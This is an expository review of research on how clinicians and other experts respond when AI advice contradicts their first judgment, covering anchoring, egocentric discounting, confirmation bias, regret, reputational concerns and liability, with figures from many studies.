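Confidence in the first answer predicts revision more consistently. When the most experienced clinicians in the study by Tschandl and colleagues disagreed with the AI, they changed 29.8% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 53.9% of those they were not. Both figures are imprecise because only 15 clinicians were in this group and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. The pattern was similar across all 302 participants, who changed 14.7% of confident diagnoses and 37.5% of unconfident ones.

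For the endoscopists who judged bowel growths, their own confidence mattered less. They switched to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements when they had been very confident and in 70% when they had very little confidence. The AI's apparent confidence mattered much more. Endoscopists adopted its answer 28% of the time when they rated its confidence very low and 89% when they rated it very high.

The AI did not display a confidence score, so the endoscopists inferred one from how steadily it kept to the same diagnosis during the video. Their impressions were useful, because the AI was right 67% of the time when they rated its confidence very low and 91% when they rated it very high. But they gave these ratings in the same session as their final diagnoses. An endoscopist who had already decided to reject the advice may have remembered the AI as less confident, which would exaggerate the effect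 of perceived confidence on whether endoscopists followed the advice.

Keeping confident answers makes sense only if confident answers are usually right. The endoscopists in that study were correct in 64% of cases when they had very little confidence and in 85% when they were very confident. Confidence was a poorer guide for the 12 dermatologists, who averaged 67% confidence in their correct first answers and 61% in their wrong ones.

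*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who were more confident in their first opinion gave it more weight when updating their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Overconfident people can therefore err twice, by starting with too extreme a view and then revising it too little.

There is less evidence on how case difficulty affects revision. Difficult cases should leave clinicians less sure and so more willing to revise, but they can also be difficult for the AI. In the Barrett's study, more than half of the endoscopists misjudged 10 of the 96 videos. Errors on cancerous and precancerous cases often occurred when the heat map marking the suspicious area kept disappearing and returning. The heat map was steady in 82% of the endoscopists' successful corrections. Clinicians may therefore find the AI's advice least convincing on the cases where they most need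 it.

Case difficulty also makes it harder to compare the effects of correct and wrong advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a mammography experiment, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was incorrect. Wrong advice probably caused part of that gap, but radiologists might also have done worse on those images without any AI.

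### Why the rates differ so much between studies

The veterinary radiologists may have revised rarely because they judged 33 findings on every image and did not want to go back over such a long list. But the 223 dermatologists answered only one question per case and revised almost as rarely, so a long list is not necessary for a low revision rate. None of these studies tested the explanation by varying only the number of questions, so it remains a conjecture.

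The studies do not show that clinicians revise more when the AI is much more accurate than they are. In the study of bowel growths, the AI outperformed the endoscopists by about 8 percentage points, excluding cases where its output seemed undecided to them, and they adopted its answer in two-thirds of disagreements. In the Barrett's study, the AI outperformed the endoscopists by 16 points, but they revised half as often.

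The same AI can improve clinicians' performance much more on one task than on another, as happened with the model tested by Yan and colleagues. When 41 clinicians used it to choose between seven types of skin lesion, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, close to the AI's own 81%. On the 128 skin conditions, the readers' average score rose from 2.83 to 3.08 on a four-point scale, only about a third of the way to the AI's 3.6. Clinicians can respond to an AI's advantage only if they know about it, and in most experiments they do not learn whether their answers were right.

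Tschandl and colleagues took cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly and altered its output to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Clinicians at every level of experience then did worse than they had on their own. A high revision rate can therefore mean that clinicians trust the AI in general but cannot tell when it is wrong.

The effect of artificial stakes is harder to assess, because only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings. Participants who know that no patient will be affected might not bother to reconsider, or might accept the AI's answer to finish sooner. Clinicians do seem to keep some of their usual priorities in experiments. Of the 12 dermatologists' switches, 72% were from benign to malignant, which is the safer direction if missing a malignancy could be fatal.

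Experiments provide better evidence on how the advice is presented. Tschandl and colleagues compared several displays based on the same AI. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when clinicians saw a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. It did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses. A single probability of malignancy does not tell a clinician which of several cancers to choose, so part of this result reflects whether the advice answered the question. The strength of the advice seems to matter too, since clinicians switched more often when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. Yet the ear doctors saw only the name of a diagnosis, with no probability or explanation, and had the highest revision rate of all.

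The three-month interval sets the ear study apart. The two studies with the highest rates both left at least two weeks between the readings so that participants would not remember the cases. In the other three, clinicians either saw their first answer again or had given it more recently, and they revised in 11% to 43% of disagreements. People who no longer remember their first answer have no earlier answer to defend or stay close to, so they can treat the AI's advice much as they would in an AI-first workflow.

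This explanation is also untested, because none of these studies compared short and long intervals for the same clinicians and AI. A short interval doesn't always produce a low rate either, since the physicians who used a GPT-4 assistant received its comments right after answering and often improved their answers. But most second-opinion workflows deliver the AI's advice while the expert still remembers the case, so the lower range of 11% to 43% is probably a better guide to them than the 79% from the ear study.

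## How does a first judgment shape the reading of later advice?

Clinicians who had weeks to forget their first answer revised it more often than clinicians who still remembered it. Cognitive psychology has three explanations for why remembering an answer might make people less likely to change it. They may adjust too little from their starting point, trust their own opinion more because they know the reasons for it, or give more weight to new evidence when it supports a choice they have already made. None of these involves a wish to save face, so they could affect an expert who only wants to get the case right.

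### Adjusting too little from the first answer

*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the question, so any effect it had on the answers was an error.

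One account of anchoring is that people start from the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop at the first value that seems acceptable. When they are unsure, many values seem acceptable, so they stop early. A doctor who raises an estimate from 20% to only 28% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% may have stopped because 28% already seemed acceptable.

People may be reluctant to revise a first judgment partly because the revision would be large. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found in seven studies with 5,279 participants that people avoid adjustments that seem extreme. Participants were less willing to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was close to the largest adjustment the task allowed. The limit gave no information about the right answer, so its effect is hard to explain as sensible use of information.

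In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, a 2022 conference paper, Lee, Woo and colleagues tested whether people stay anchored to their own estimates when they get AI advice. They asked 257 business students in South Korea to each rate the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a 20-grade scale. The students then saw the rating of an AI that was more accurate than they were, and they could change their own rating only if they said they would accept the advice. They accepted it for 2,520 of 7,710 ratings (33%).

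Students accepted the AI's advice more often when it was further from their own rating, with the acceptance rate rising by about seven percentage points for each extra grade of distance. But among students who accepted the advice, those who started further from the AI's rating moved a smaller fraction of the way towards it. Lee and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, meaning that people are more likely to move when the gap is large, but their first estimate still limits how far they go.

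The detailed results support that interpretation only weakly. For students who started with only their own estimate, each extra grade of distance reduced the fraction by about 0.002, so even a ten-grade gap would reduce it by only 0.02. The effect was about six times as large for students who had also seen the company's rating from the previous year. People who simply took a weighted average of the two ratings would also produce a nearly constant fraction. The researchers did not measure confidence or reasoning, so they could not tell these possibilities apart.

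*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the full project of six studies, which found the same overall pattern. Participants' first estimates also moved closer to the AI's over the three sessions. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, adds that full-time employees behaved much like the students and that people also stayed close to their first estimates when the adviser was human. Participants who moved further towards the AI's estimates were more accurate, which suggests that most participants moved too little.

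Anchoring explains numerical estimates better than yes-or-no decisions, because people can move an estimate part of the way towards the advice. A radiologist who has reported a scan as normal must either keep that judgment or change it to report a nodule.

### Knowing one's own reasons but not the adviser's

A doctor who has examined a scan knows which features led to their diagnosis and how clear those features were. If the AI gives a different answer, the doctor usually sees only that answer or a marked area on the scan. Yaniv proposes that egocentric discounting occurs because people weight opinions by the supporting evidence they can call to mind, and they can recall more of it for their own.

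In his first experiment, 30 students estimated the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw an estimate from another student, chosen at random, and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for each accurate answer. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 50 years compared with the participants' 56. But the participants gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, while the best weight, calculated from the true dates, would have averaged 0.44. For 28 of the 30 students, the average weight was below 0.5.

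If Yaniv's explanation is right, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own answer. The more accurate half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was near their own estimate and 0.17 when it was far from it. For the less knowledgeable half, the weight stayed between 0.44 and 0.53. If experts resemble the more knowledgeable students, they will discount advice most when it differs most from their own view, including when they have made a large mistake.

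For numerical estimates, discounting costs less than one might expect. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of w leaves this share of the original squared error:

w² + (1 − w)²

The share is 1 with no weight on the advice and 0.5 with equal weights. It is about 0.61 with Yaniv's weight of 0.27, so a small move towards the advice achieves nearly four-fifths of the possible improvement. Similarly, when Yaniv recalculated his students' answers with an extra 0.17 of weight on the advice, their errors shrank by only a further 3% to 6%. A small move helps less in yes-or-no decisions, because it often leaves the answer unchanged.

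Other experiments suggest that people discount advice but still respond to its quality. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that participants gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained people to different levels on a task and then offered them advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, and everyone took more from advisers more experienced than themselves. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as sharing responsibility when an error would be serious.

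### Does recording the first answer make the difference?

Anchoring and egocentric discounting both predict that people will stay close to their first answer, but they differ on what would happen if nobody asked for that answer. If a recorded number acts as the anchor, people should use the advice more when they haven't recorded one. If people discount advice because they know their own reasons, they should do so once they have looked at the case, even without recording an answer.

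Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this by asking students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew the food, gave a first estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and could revise. A "blindfolded" group saw a letter in place of the food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

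The blindfolded students were more accurate, missing by 66 calories on average, while the students who knew the food missed by 91 before seeing the advice and 76 afterwards. Those who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions available, including their own, but were about as accurate as the average of any two. A simple average of all six would have missed by 55.

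In a second experiment, the researchers did not ask for a first estimate. Students who knew the food saw its name and six other people's estimates together and gave a single answer. They missed by 76 calories again, while a new blindfolded group missed by 66. Recording a first estimate seems to have made little difference. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form a private opinion as soon as they know what they are judging, and then favour advice that agrees with it.

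If this also applies to experts, a hospital could not solve the problem by no longer asking doctors to record a provisional judgment, because doctors who saw the scan before the advice would already have an opinion. The experiment does not completely rule out anchoring, since a private estimate could also act as an anchor. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think this is unlikely, because theories of anchoring deal with one starting value and explain little about how people combine several pieces of advice.

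Their third experiment showed that order can still matter. Students who did not know which food they were judging first estimated its calories from five other people's answers, then learned its name and could revise. They changed about 80% of their estimates, but their final answers were still off by only 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who saw the name and the advice together. Considering the advice before forming an opinion seems to have preserved its influence. The students did not notice this benefit. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60% once they knew the food, although their accuracy did not improve.

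How far this applies to medicine is uncertain. The students were guessing at calories, and each had five or six advisers who knew about as much as they did, whereas a radiologist usually has one AI adviser and much relevant training. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that people who know more than their advisers may be right to favour their own opinion.

### How a first answer becomes a test of the advice

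In the age-guessing experiments in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), typical advice influenced people's answers less when they saw it first. If people simply stayed close to whatever they saw first, seeing this advice first would have brought their answers closer to it.

Confidence in the advice helps explain this result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of the studies, which had 605 participants. People who guessed before seeing the advice trusted it more than those who saw it before the photograph. Those who guessed first could compare the advice with their own number. They trusted and followed the advice if the two were close, and tended to ignore it if they were far apart.

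In another of the studies, with 1,232 people, those who guessed first were more accurate overall, partly because extreme advice misled them less. Both groups did better than people without advice.

These results suggest that advice given after a person has reached an answer can have a great deal of influence when it roughly agrees with that answer, which is also when it has the least to correct. On a yes-or-no question, advice either matches the expert's answer or contradicts it, so an expert who judges advice by how close it is to their own answer will trust the AI most when it changes nothing. Judging advice by closeness may also be a good way to reject bad advice. Someone with no independent evidence about an adviser can reasonably treat a wild disagreement as a sign that one of them is wrong, and that may more likely be the adviser.

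### Giving more weight to evidence that supports the first choice

A first choice might also change how people weigh later evidence. An expert who has made a choice may give extra weight to evidence for it and less to evidence against it. The expert would then discount the AI's advice when it conflicts with that choice, and might even become overconfident when it matches.

Talluri, Urai and colleagues studied how a first judgment affects the use of later evidence when there is no adviser (*Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, 2018). Participants watched a stream of numbers. Halfway through, they had to say whether the average was above or below 50, and at the end they estimated the average of the whole stream (Talluri, *Our own choices generate biases for subsequent decisions*). Numbers in the second half counted for more in the final estimate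 if they agreed with the halfway choice.

*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, a follow-up by the same group, sets out how the researchers measured the bias. They modelled each final estimate as

estimate = w₁ × average of first half + w₂ × average of second half + error

and fitted the weights separately for streams in which the second half supported the earlier choice and streams in which it did not. The bias is the difference between the two values of w₂. Someone who wanted an accurate average should have given the second half the same weight either way, because every number is equally relevant to the average. Distrust of an adviser cannot explain the difference either, since nobody was giving advice.

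A later study of brain activity, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, suggests that people register contrary evidence but make less use of it. The researchers found no sign that the brain represented this evidence less precisely. If doctors treat an AI's flag the same way, making the flag more conspicuous might help little, because they have already seen it. This is speculative, since nobody in these experiments was reading medical images.

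*Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength* (Kappes, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar asymmetry with advice from another person. Participants bet on their own judgments, learned a partner's opinion and could then change their bets. According to Roanoke Innovates (2019), they raised their bets significantly when the partner agreed but lowered them only slightly when the partner disagreed. They also considered how strongly the partner held an opinion when it supported their own, but largely failed to do so when it contradicted theirs.

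If that finding applies to AI advice, a confidence score should have little effect when the AI disagrees with the expert, but studies of clinicians do not support this. The endoscopists who judged bowel growths adopted the AI's answer far more often when it seemed very confident, and clinicians classifying skin lesions switched more often when the AI strongly favored its own diagnosis over theirs. The endoscopists had waited at least two weeks between readings, which may have weakened any commitment to their first answer. The clinicians in the skin study had no such interval, so a delay cannot explain their response.

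The most relevant evidence on doctors comes from *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012), which tested whether physicians interpret new information about a patient in favour of the diagnosis that is already leading. The researchers gave 102 family physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses and opening information that favoured one of them. The physicians then rated how far each further piece of information supported one diagnosis over the other.

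Among physicians who had begun to lean towards the diagnosis favoured by the opening information, 56% still held to it after reading conflicting information. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that physicians who distorted the information more were more likely to stay committed (odds ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). The link is statistically significant but modest. Family physicians distorted information less than most other groups tested in this way. Distortion seemed to decline after ten years in practice, which does not fit the idea that senior doctors are the most attached to their first impressions.

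In an earlier study, *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009), family physicians considered a patient whose symptoms could indicate a heart problem or a pulled muscle. Those who favoured a pulled muscle played down important symptoms until they fitted that diagnosis, while those who favoured a heart problem treated the same symptoms as evidence for it. Most said they were fairly or very certain.

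Doctors can have good reasons to doubt evidence that contradicts a likely diagnosis. If a healthy young patient has one alarming test result, a test error may be more probable than the disease. But a doctor's starting opinion should mainly affect the final diagnosis. It should not normally change how strongly a particular symptom favours one disease over another, so the physicians' ratings of individual symptoms are better evidence of bias than the fact that 56% of them kept their diagnosis. The ratings are imperfect too, because the meaning of a symptom can depend on what the doctor already knows about the patient, and some physicians may have rated the whole case instead of the new item.

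### When staying put is a sensible use of information

Researchers have also applied the term anchoring to people who follow an AI's answer, and Collins objects to this. He discusses two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match. In the test after the first training session, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, reducing its accuracy to 58%.

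In the second experiment, the AI was about 60% accurate. People working alone did better than people with AI advice on the cases where the AI was wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harm from anchoring bias. Collins replies that the participants had good reason to follow an adviser they believed was 85% accurate. To avoid being misled, they would have had to ignore it completely and lose its help on the cases where it was right. People with AI advice did much better on those cases. In his view, the AI's answer was information, and using information that turns out to be wrong is not in itself a bias.

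Collins thinks people more often make the opposite mistake and move too far from good advice. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. Those who could change ten of the forecasts made them less accurate, and those who could adjust each forecast by a limited amount made them neither more nor less accurate.

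The same objection applies to experts who stay close to their own judgments. A provisional judgment also contains information, often a great deal of it. Suppose an expert is answering a yes-or-no question and has a probability d of being right on this case, while the AI has a probability a. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + d(1 − a))

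This probability is above one-half only when a is greater than d. An AI that is right 90% of the time should persuade a doctor who is 80% sure, because the AI has a 69% chance of being right when they disagree. It should not persuade a doctor who is 95% sure, provided that doctor is right in 95% of such cases. If the doctor who is 80% sure believes the AI is right only 70% of the time, keeping the first answer is reasonable given that belief, even if the belief is wrong.

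Experts may rarely revise their judgments because they reason poorly, are overconfident, or misjudge the AI's accuracy. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that caution towards advisers may be a sensible general habit. People in judge-advisor experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but in everyday life some advisers are careless or dishonest, and trusting them can do serious harm. This caution is harder to justify when a hospital has tested the adviser and knows how often it is right.

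Two tests could separate bias from sensible caution. In the first, researchers could give experts the same facts in different orders, so that different groups begin by favouring different diagnoses. If the groups still reach different diagnoses after seeing all the facts and the same AI advice, the order must have influenced them, even though order usually carries no information. The second test is Yaniv's comparison of actual and ideal weights, but it works only if participants know how accurate the adviser is. Researchers would need to tell experts the AI's record on similar cases, ask how sure they are of their own answers, and check whether they revise when the AI is more likely to be right.

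A third comparison would test whether experts defend an answer more when it is their own. Half the experts could receive advice after giving their own answer, and the other half after seeing the same answer from a colleague of equal skill. If experts defend their own answer more than the colleague's, the content of the answer cannot be the reason. Giving some of them the AI's reasons as well as its conclusion would then show whether the difference arises because experts know the reasons for their own answer but not for the AI's.

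### How much of this applies to experts using AI

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks with students or online participants. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 management and psychology studies published between 2006 and 2020. They found that the research was split between laboratory experiments and observational studies of advice in real organisations. Only the experiments can isolate a cause, but unlike the observational studies, they seldom involve experts doing their own jobs.

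The experiments closest to AI second opinions each have an important limitation. Kostopoulou and colleagues studied practising physicians but gave them no advice from a person or an AI. Lee and colleagues used AI advice, but their main participants were students, and they inferred anchoring from the answers rather than measuring it. Yaniv's experiments separate possible causes more carefully, but they asked students history questions, which gave them little reason to feel like experts.

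A recent study gives little support to the theory of egocentric discounting. In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026) asked 549 UK professionals to make a budget decision and then showed them AI input. Only 156 (28.4%) changed their decision. The researchers expected people with more confidence in their own creative ability to revise less, but this confidence did not predict revision by itself. This is a weak test of the theory, because creative confidence is not the same as knowing about budgets. The study also counted any change as a revision, including moves away from the AI's recommendation.

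The clinical studies do not clearly support one explanation over the others either. The ear doctors' high revision rate after three months fits anchoring and selective weighing, because both seem to depend on remembering the first answer. It fits egocentric discounting less well, because the doctors looked at each image again and could form their own reasons, while the AI gave them only the name of a diagnosis. But the AI was also much more accurate than the doctors, and they may have revised their answers because they realised this.

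## Do experts keep to a judgment to justify or protect themselves?

An expert who suspects that the AI is right may still have reasons to keep the first answer. Changing it means accepting that it was wrong, which can be unpleasant even if nobody else finds out, and the expert may expect to regret the change if it turns out badly. Other reasons are social. Colleagues may think less of an expert who defers to software, patients may lose trust, and a lawyer may one day read the record.

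These motives lead to different predictions from anchoring. An anchored radiologist should stay close to the first answer whether or not anyone will see the final one. A radiologist protecting a reputation should revise less when the first answer is signed or when colleagues can see the change. Private discomfort doesn't depend on anyone else seeing the change, but it should grow with the radiologist's responsibility for the first answer and with the harm a mistake would cause. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit should favour whichever answer is easier to defend in court, which is not always the first one.

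### Discomfort at having been wrong

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people want their beliefs and actions to be consistent, and that a conflict between them causes discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance. A doctor who sees herself as careful and then learns that she may have missed a tumour can resolve the conflict by admitting the mistake or by deciding that the AI is wrong. The greater the dissonance, the more pressure people feel to reduce it, so she might defend her answer hardest when the mistake would be most serious.

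Researchers often infer dissonance from what people say instead of measuring the feeling. In *Relationship between characteristics of health professionals and the respect for the autonomy of cancer patients at the end of life*, more than half of the professionals gave contradictory justifications for their choices. After noticing these contradictions, the researchers added an analysis in which they interpreted them as dissonance.

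Staw (1976) tested a related idea, which he called escalation of commitment: people put more resources into a failing course of action when they are responsible for starting it. Participants imagined working for a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would get extra funding, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then saw how both lines had performed over the next five years and divided a further $20 million between them. People gave far more money to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves. Both groups knew which line had received the earlier funding, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

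Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the same story to 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising line. FORRT's replication database entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists this failure and a 2022 study with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

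In the original study, Staw asked the responsible participants to justify their first choice briefly, but Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish study. This difference could matter for second opinions, because people may defend a choice more once they have written down reasons for it, as radiologists do in a report. Nobody has shown this for AI advice, and Staw's task is only loosely comparable to diagnosis, because his participants had to spend more money to continue, whereas keeping a diagnosis takes no further effort.

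If experts keep to a judgment because they were responsible for it, someone else could make the later decision. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this approach in a working organisation and found support for it only under some conditions.

### Regret after changing one's mind

Even a successful change of mind can leave people dissatisfied. *Revisions and Regret* (Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen, 2013) studied this with three games played against a computer. In the first, 109 students proposed how to split a sum of money. If the computer rejected the offer, neither side got anything. Science Norway's *The cost of changing your mind* explains that half of the students could revise their offer before learning the outcome. Those who revised regretted their final offer more than those who could have revised but didn't.

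The other two experiments used a trust game and a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which switching improves the odds of winning. As in the first experiment, people who changed their minds reported much stronger regret than others did, although their outcomes were just as good in these two experiments and better in the first.

Kirkebøen suggests that someone who changes a decision has a specific alternative to look back on, and has probably considered more options. A doctor who replaces her diagnosis on the AI's advice knows which diagnosis she gave up. But a doctor who rejects the advice can also look back on a specific alternative, the AI's answer, so changing a decision may add less regret when an AI gives a second opinion than it did in these games.

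The players also chose whether to revise, and those who did may have been less happy with their options from the start. Kirkebøen and colleagues ruled out differences in gender and in general tendency to regret as explanations, but not this difference in initial satisfaction. They measured regret after the outcome, so the experiments do not show that people keep their first answer because they expect to regret a change.

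People may be more likely to regret following an AI than following an expert. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants considered a new employee's choice between advice from an AI and advice from an expert. They expressed regret more often when the employee had chosen the AI's advice. However, they were explaining a hypothetical decision rather than revising one of their own.

### How physicians reason when the AI disagrees

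Jussupow and colleagues studied physicians' reasoning more directly by asking them to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a serious lung condition. The main experiment involved 47 novices, 26 of them medical students and 21 with up to a year of clinical experience. They were told that the AI was 90% accurate, and each diagnosed one case without it, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The advice appeared together with a lung scan and a table of measurements, so the AI was not giving a second opinion. In a smaller version, 21 other novices and eight experienced radiologists gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's.

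The 47 novices were right 77% of the time without AI, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Assuming that nobody abandoned an impression the AI had confirmed, the published counts suggest that novices corrected 4 of 8 errors and gave up 12 of 36 correct answers when the AI contradicted their first impression.

Jussupow and colleagues distinguish between self-monitoring, in which physicians assess their own reasoning, and system-monitoring, in which they assess the AI's. When physicians disagreed with the AI, they first compared their belief in their own ability with their belief in the AI's. If one belief was much stronger, they followed it without checking the case again. Otherwise, they went back to the scan and the measurements, and their decision depended on whose reasoning they checked. The table lists the patterns that could lead to mistakes and the one that usually avoided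 them.

| Pattern | What the physician did | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI-based confirmation | Formed a first impression from the AI's answer | Accepting wrong advice |
| Ignoring the AI | Trusted their own ability and did not recheck the data | Rejecting correct advice |
| Favouring the AI | Trusted the AI's ability and did not recheck the data | Accepting wrong advice |
| Self-justification | Rechecked only the evidence behind their own answer | Rejecting correct advice |
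| Supporting the AI | Looked for evidence that the AI was right | Accepting wrong advice |
| Explaining away | Looked for a reason why the AI had gone wrong | Rejecting correct advice |
| Active consideration | Checked both answers against the data | Usually none |

One participant saw signs of COPD but settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that often accompanies it, because this seemed compatible with the AI's wrong answer of "no COPD". Another explained away the AI's answer by pointing to a single lung density value. The advice was wrong in that case, but the same habit would have led her to reject correct advice.

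The researchers use "self-justification" to describe a way of reasoning, which does not establish a motive. A physician who rechecks only the original evidence may be protecting their self-image, or may think that this evidence matters most. The confidence ratings don't fit self-protection very well. If defending an answer relieved the discomfort of doubt, physicians should have felt better afterwards, but confidence averaged only 2.13 for self-justification, compared with 3.30 for active consideration. Explaining away fits dissonance reduction better, because those physicians averaged 3.34 and were highly satisfied with their decisions. However, each average comes from few decisions.

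The study also included 12 experienced radiologists, eight of whom made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The radiologists were right 83% of the time without AI, 83% with correct advice and 67% with wrong advice. They were more likely than the novices to ignore advice that contradicted them, even when it was correct. This could reflect professional pride, but novices also ignored the AI more often when they had judged first. Because two-thirds of the radiologists judged first, the study cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of timing.

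### When someone else can see the change

The strongest evidence for a social motive comes from online workers. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers in the United States to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was 85% accurate and that an HR specialist would help decide who got further work at double the pay. The specialist saw the accuracy of every worker's final answers and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

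Workers switched their answers in 30.5% of cases when the specialist could not see their switches and in 26.2% when the specialist could. When switches were visible, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers also took slightly longer over their first answers, but these answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing which advice to accept.

Almog adds a penalty for appearances to the rule that people should switch when the AI is more likely to be right. If p is the worker's probability of being right, κ is the AI's and the penalty is worth λ in accuracy, the worker should switch only when

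p < κ − λ

If an AI is 85% accurate and switching to its answer carries a penalty of five percentage points, a worker who is 82% sure of their first answer would keep it, although the AI is more likely to be right. Anchoring could also make workers keep too many of their first answers, but it does not explain why they would keep more when an evaluator can see them switch.

Almog also investigated what the workers feared. After the task, they chose whether public feedback on their profile should emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled among workers told that the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. Almog had reminded them that heavy AI use might worry employers. This may have increased their concern, but the reminder did not mention confidence.

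The fear of being marked down for switching to the AI's answer was also realistic. When Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they had a financial incentive to favour whoever would be most accurate. Telling workers that the specialist had been assured of their good record did not remove the effect.

Money is not necessary for the effect either. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog told half of 220 participants that a researcher would review their AI use in a short video call, which could not affect their pay. They used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

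These experiments cannot show whether people were embarrassed about being wrong or about needing an AI, because each switch revealed both. Showing some workers the same suggestions under a human colleague's name would help separate the two. The participants were also not experts defending a professional judgment. Physicians may have similar worries, though. In a study by Yang and colleagues (2025), cited by Almog, physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

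### What patients think of a doctor whom the AI contradicts

When a patient sees an AI disagree with a doctor, the doctor's standing may suffer before the doctor has decided how to respond. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State study that tested this with 135 US adults. Participants had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. A separate AI assistant then agreed or disagreed.

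Agreement made the recommendation more credible. Disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and made the doctor seem lazier. Both effects occurred only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like, and the effect on uncertainty was especially strong among those who thought machines were more accurate and objective than people.

A doctor who expects this reaction may prefer not to tell patients about the disagreement. The experiment did not compare doctors who changed their minds with doctors who did not, so it is less clear that keeping the original recommendation would benefit the doctor. The researchers suggest explaining to patients why the AI might disagree, for example because its data came mainly from a different population. Patients might then see the doctor as having thought about the case, whatever the final decision.

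According to *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, early studies found that people judged doctors who used such aids less competent and professional than doctors who relied on their own judgment, but more recent research found that people appreciate professionals who use them. Physicians may therefore be protecting themselves against a reaction that is becoming less common.

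### Liability can favour either answer

Fear of a lawsuit is common among radiologists. *Radiologist burnout* describes a survey in which this fear was a source of stress for more than half of breast-imaging specialists. It should discourage radiologists from changing an answer only if changing it looks riskier than keeping it, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting an AI's warning can be riskier than accepting it.

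Researchers including Bernstein and Baird, both at Brown University, published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025 about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Two groups of 652 and 682 people read about the case, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* In the brain-bleed version, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that chance could explain. The share was 73% when the AI had found the bleed, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

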